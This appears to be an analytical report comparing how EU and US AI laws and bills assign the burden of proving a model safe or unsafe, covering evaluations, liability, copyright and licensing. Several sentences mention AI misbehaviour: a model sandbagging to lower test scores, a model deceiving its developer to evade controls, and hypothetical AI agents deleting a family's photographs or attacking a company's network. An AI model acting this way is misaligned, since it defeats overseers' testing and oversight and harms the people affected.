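Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same amount of data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. If the larger model had 17 billion active parameters, training it would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

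The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Not testing the model doesn't help the developer, because it then has little to submit.

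The best feature of the presumption is probably that it rests on the amount of computation used in training. Bad prompts, a poor harness or a sandbagging model can lower a test score, but none of them changes that amount. The Commission still depends on the developer for the figure, although hardware purchases and electricity use offer a rough check.

Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, though. It ignores how much computing a model uses when it answers, which can greatly affect what it achieves. The threshold also stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A new model just above 10²⁵ may be well behind the leaders, so its developer might have a good case for an exemption. For a small but unusually capable model, the burden falls on the Commission, which can place the model in the class but has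 to justify the decision using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

### What the Commission can demand

For models in this class, the Act requires developers to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can request documents to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

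The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for refusing access or supplying misleading information, as well as for breaking the main duties. The Commission therefore does not have to prove that a model is dangerous to penalise a developer for blocking a test.

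The duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, so by early December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months. The Act's effect on testing depends on how readily the Commission uses these powers.

Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means. The Code's standard is elicitation at least as good as the state of the art, with suitable tools, computing budgets, prompts and fine-tuning. The elicitation should match both what relevant attackers could manage and how people are expected to use the model. A developer that follows the Code could not rely on a weak harness to support a claim that its model lacks an ability.

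The Code calls for testing by qualified independent evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This is a sensible default, because a missing outside test counts against the developer without automatically stopping the release. But the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give this uncertainty.

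The Code also doesn't precisely define the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Its normal minimum of 20 business days is easier to check. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators got a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

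### When an AI product causes damage

The AI Act lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation afterwards. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then generally stay under the 1985 rules. It will be some time before judgments show how courts apply the new rules.

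Suppose an AI assistant deletes a family's photographs. The owner initially has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

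If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The owner still has to prove her loss. She also has to prove that the defect caused it, unless the damage is typical of that kind of defect, in which case the court presumes causation as well. The developer can rebut either presumption.

Disclosure may not be enough if the evidence consists of millions of lines of logs. The directive therefore adds a presumption for cases in which the claimant would face excessive difficulty, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, in proving the defect, its link to the damage, or both. The court presumes whatever she can't prove, provided she shows that it is likely. Developers worry that every case about a neural network could qualify as excessively difficult, but the claimant would still have to show likelihood.

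How much this helps her depends on the country. In Germany, a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a claim is true, so a presumption based on likelihood could lower the standard of proof considerably. In Ireland, where civil claims are already decided on the balance of probabilities, it may add little.

A developer only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, which leaves a gap if it never kept any logs. A court also presumes a defect if the product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and these can include a requirement to equip the product with logging. Without such a requirement, the owner would have to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

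Not testing is a poor strategy under the directive. A developer can sometimes escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but this depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the developer had found out. Some countries may remove this defence altogether.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to property and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't help a company whose network an AI agent has attacked, or a novelist whose only complaint is that a developer copied her book.

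### Presuming that a work was in the training data

Lawmakers have proposed several presumptions for cases like the novelist's, with different triggers. They all concern whether the developer used a work, and leave open whether the use was lawful. An EU copyright exception allows much copying for text and data mining unless rights holders have reserved their rights, and US developers can argue fair use.

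The bill that the French Senate passed in April 2026 has the broadest trigger. It presumes that an AI system has used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output makes such use plausible. The developer then has to prove otherwise. An author who shows that the model reproduced a long passage of her work wins on the question of use if the developer offers no evidence against it, but she loses if she has no indication at all. The Senate's vote sent the bill to the National Assembly but did not make it law.

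In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament instead called for a rebuttable presumption of use when a developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution isn't binding, because only the Commission can propose the necessary EU law. The presumption would be easier to trigger for an author who has no suspicious output, since she would only have to show that the developer failed to make the required disclosures.

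Current EU disclosures are too general to tell a novelist whether her book was used in training. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and they must list the main datasets and the largest web domains they collected data from in the Commission's template. A novel in a collection of 200,000 books would not appear by name. Presuming use when a developer publishes no summary would penalize that developer, but the author of an obscure book still couldn't find out whether a developer that complied had used it.

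In the United States, the proposed Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would give rights holders direct access to the records. A rights holder who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of the relevant material, or records that identify it. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

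This would help the novelist more than the French bill would if her book left no trace in the model's output. She would not have to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing the records. But this approach, too, is weak when the developer has no records to produce. Unless the law also specifies which records developers must keep, the developer could argue that it complied by handing over everything it still had.

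Rights holders argue that only developers know what they collected, and that developers chose to collect it without asking. Developers reply that they would have to prove a negative about billions of files, many of which lack reliable ownership information. They also fear losing trade secrets and facing many speculative claims.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds when a developer has kept its data, because the developer can search that data for a particular text. It is much stronger for an old model whose files no longer exist. The danger of speculative claims depends on what evidence triggers the default. A membership score with an unknown false positive rate should not count as evidence that a text was plausibly used, but a canary that ranks first among 1,000 strings should.

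If the training files are gone, a developer may have to pay for a book it never used. Legislators could limit this risk by applying the presumption only to models trained after the law takes effect, since their developers would know which records to keep.

### American disclosure laws

US states have mostly chosen disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly supported licences for powerful models, but says the emerging consensus now centres on publishing safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws along these lines in California, New York and Illinois.

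California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

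A model stays on the market if nobody proves anything. To penalize a developer, the state has to show that the developer failed to publish something, made a misleading statement or didn't follow its framework, but not that the model is dangerous. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer wrongly claims that its model can't help build a weapon, the state may still lose its case, because it would have to show that the claim was unreasonable or dishonest. A developer that tested badly but in good faith has an obvious defence.

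Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, so they have some reason to promise less. A company that runs four of the five independent tests it promised has broken its commitment, even if a competitor complies by promising and running only one. Customers and journalists can criticise a weak framework because it is published, but the state can't reject it merely because its tests are easy.

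New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027, and the state again has to prove that the developer breached its duties.

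The wording of those duties affects how much the state has to prove. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft called the Great American AI Act. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, a condition the federal draft didn't include. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident also didn't require actual harm, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include.

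### A voluntary scheme that works like a licence

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 puts no formal burden of proof on developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

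Ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, and rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

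The Center argues that the threat of export controls has made the scheme voluntary in name only. Two cases can't show how the government will treat every future model, but a developer that saw its rival lose access to the market has good reason to comply. In practice, the developer may have to satisfy the government that a release is safe, even though the order doesn't require this.

The developer would also have to do this without knowing the standard. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. With a published licensing rule, the developer would at least know what it had to prove and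 have something to challenge in court.

In early December, the administration and AI companies added deadlines to a separate accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the accord itself gives nobody a right to stop a release if a company never hires an auditor.

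A coalition of campaign groups had criticised this kind of arrangement in a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). The coalition argues that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and it wants government standards and mandatory independent audits.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they assign the burden of proof differently. None had become law by early December 2026.

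The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under an earlier draft, government-licensed auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and a developer that failed to report a hazard they found would pay $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry group NetChoice objected that audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify blocking a model, so an inconclusive audit would normally leave it on the market.

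Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a model is released. Independent organisations would do the testing, and if the evidence were inconclusive, the model would stay off the market.

The SAFE AI Act mixes the two approaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would presumably have to show this. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, wants companies to "show they've done their homework", according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also stop a model in an emergency, but would need grounds to believe it posed a serious and immediate danger.

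The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help the company whose network was hacked, since the EU directive does not cover it. The company would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, but it would still have to trace the attack to the developer's model.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to show what | If nobody proves anything |
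|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state, that the developer broke its duties | The model stays available |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The state, that the developer broke its duties | The model stays available |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nobody formally, but the developer may have to satisfy the government in practice | Release is lawful under the order, but the government may intervene by other means |
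| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | The government, that it should block the model | The model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The developer, that the model should receive approval | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer, that it meets the standards; the government, that there is an emergency | The developer fails the ordinary safety check, but the government can't justify an emergency halt |

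Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency power would start almost immediately. During those 18 months, the government would have to show danger, even if the bill later put that burden on developers.

An approval law also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to enforce it. If five developers each release one model a month and every test takes 20 business days, the agency needs about five teams working full time. With only two teams, it has to delay safe models, shorten the tests or approve some models without testing them. The Institute suggests that, while there are so few developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors.

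The US Constitution may limit how far a licensing law can shift the burden of proof onto developers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a law requiring approval before anyone could show a film, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to prove the film was unprotected speech and that a court had to rule promptly. If courts treated releasing a model as protected speech, they might require the government to justify refusing a license. Developers would argue that a model's code and output are speech, while the government could reply that it was regulating what the model can do. Until courts decide, developers could use this argument to challenge a law that makes them prove safety.

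Some proposals could make intervention harder than it is now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers on these grounds and considers it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. A law that gives the government a formal power to block models can still protect developers if it sets a demanding standard and removes the government's other options.

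### What each default rewards

A default also affects what evidence exists in the next dispute, because developers can respond to it by testing more, testing less, keeping better records or deleting the ones they have.

| Default | Effect on testing | Effect on records |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's computing threshold | Rewards testing, since an untested model is hard to exempt | Rewards keeping evidence that could support an exemption |
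| Adverse inference | May discourage tests whose results could come out in court | Rewards keeping records once a dispute is likely, but allows routine deletion before then |
| Duty to disclose existing evidence | Rewards ignorance, unless the law also requires tests | Rewards having little to disclose, unless the law also requires records |
| Product liability presumptions | Rewards testing if the results could rebut a presumption | Rewards keeping useful logs, especially where the law requires logging |
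| Approval before release | Rewards tests that find nothing | Rewards keeping favourable results and losing the others |
| The state has to prove danger | Gives a developer that fears bad results little reason to test | Gives it little reason to keep damaging records |

Requiring approval before release does the most to make developers produce evidence, but it also gives them the strongest reason to submit only favourable results. Drug regulators faced a similar problem with unpublished trials, and US law now requires sponsors to register many trials in a public database. An AI regulator could make developers register each major safety evaluation before running it. The regulator could then see if a result was missing and presume it was unfavourable until the developer explained why it was missing.

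The same method works for training data. A law could require developers to keep a searchable copy or index of what they used for as long as authors can sue over the model. If a developer couldn't produce it, a court would presume that an author's plausible claim of use was true. This would apply whether the developer had deleted the records deliberately or never made them, so the author would no longer have to prove why they were missing. The developer could avoid the presumption by keeping records it needed to train the model anyway.
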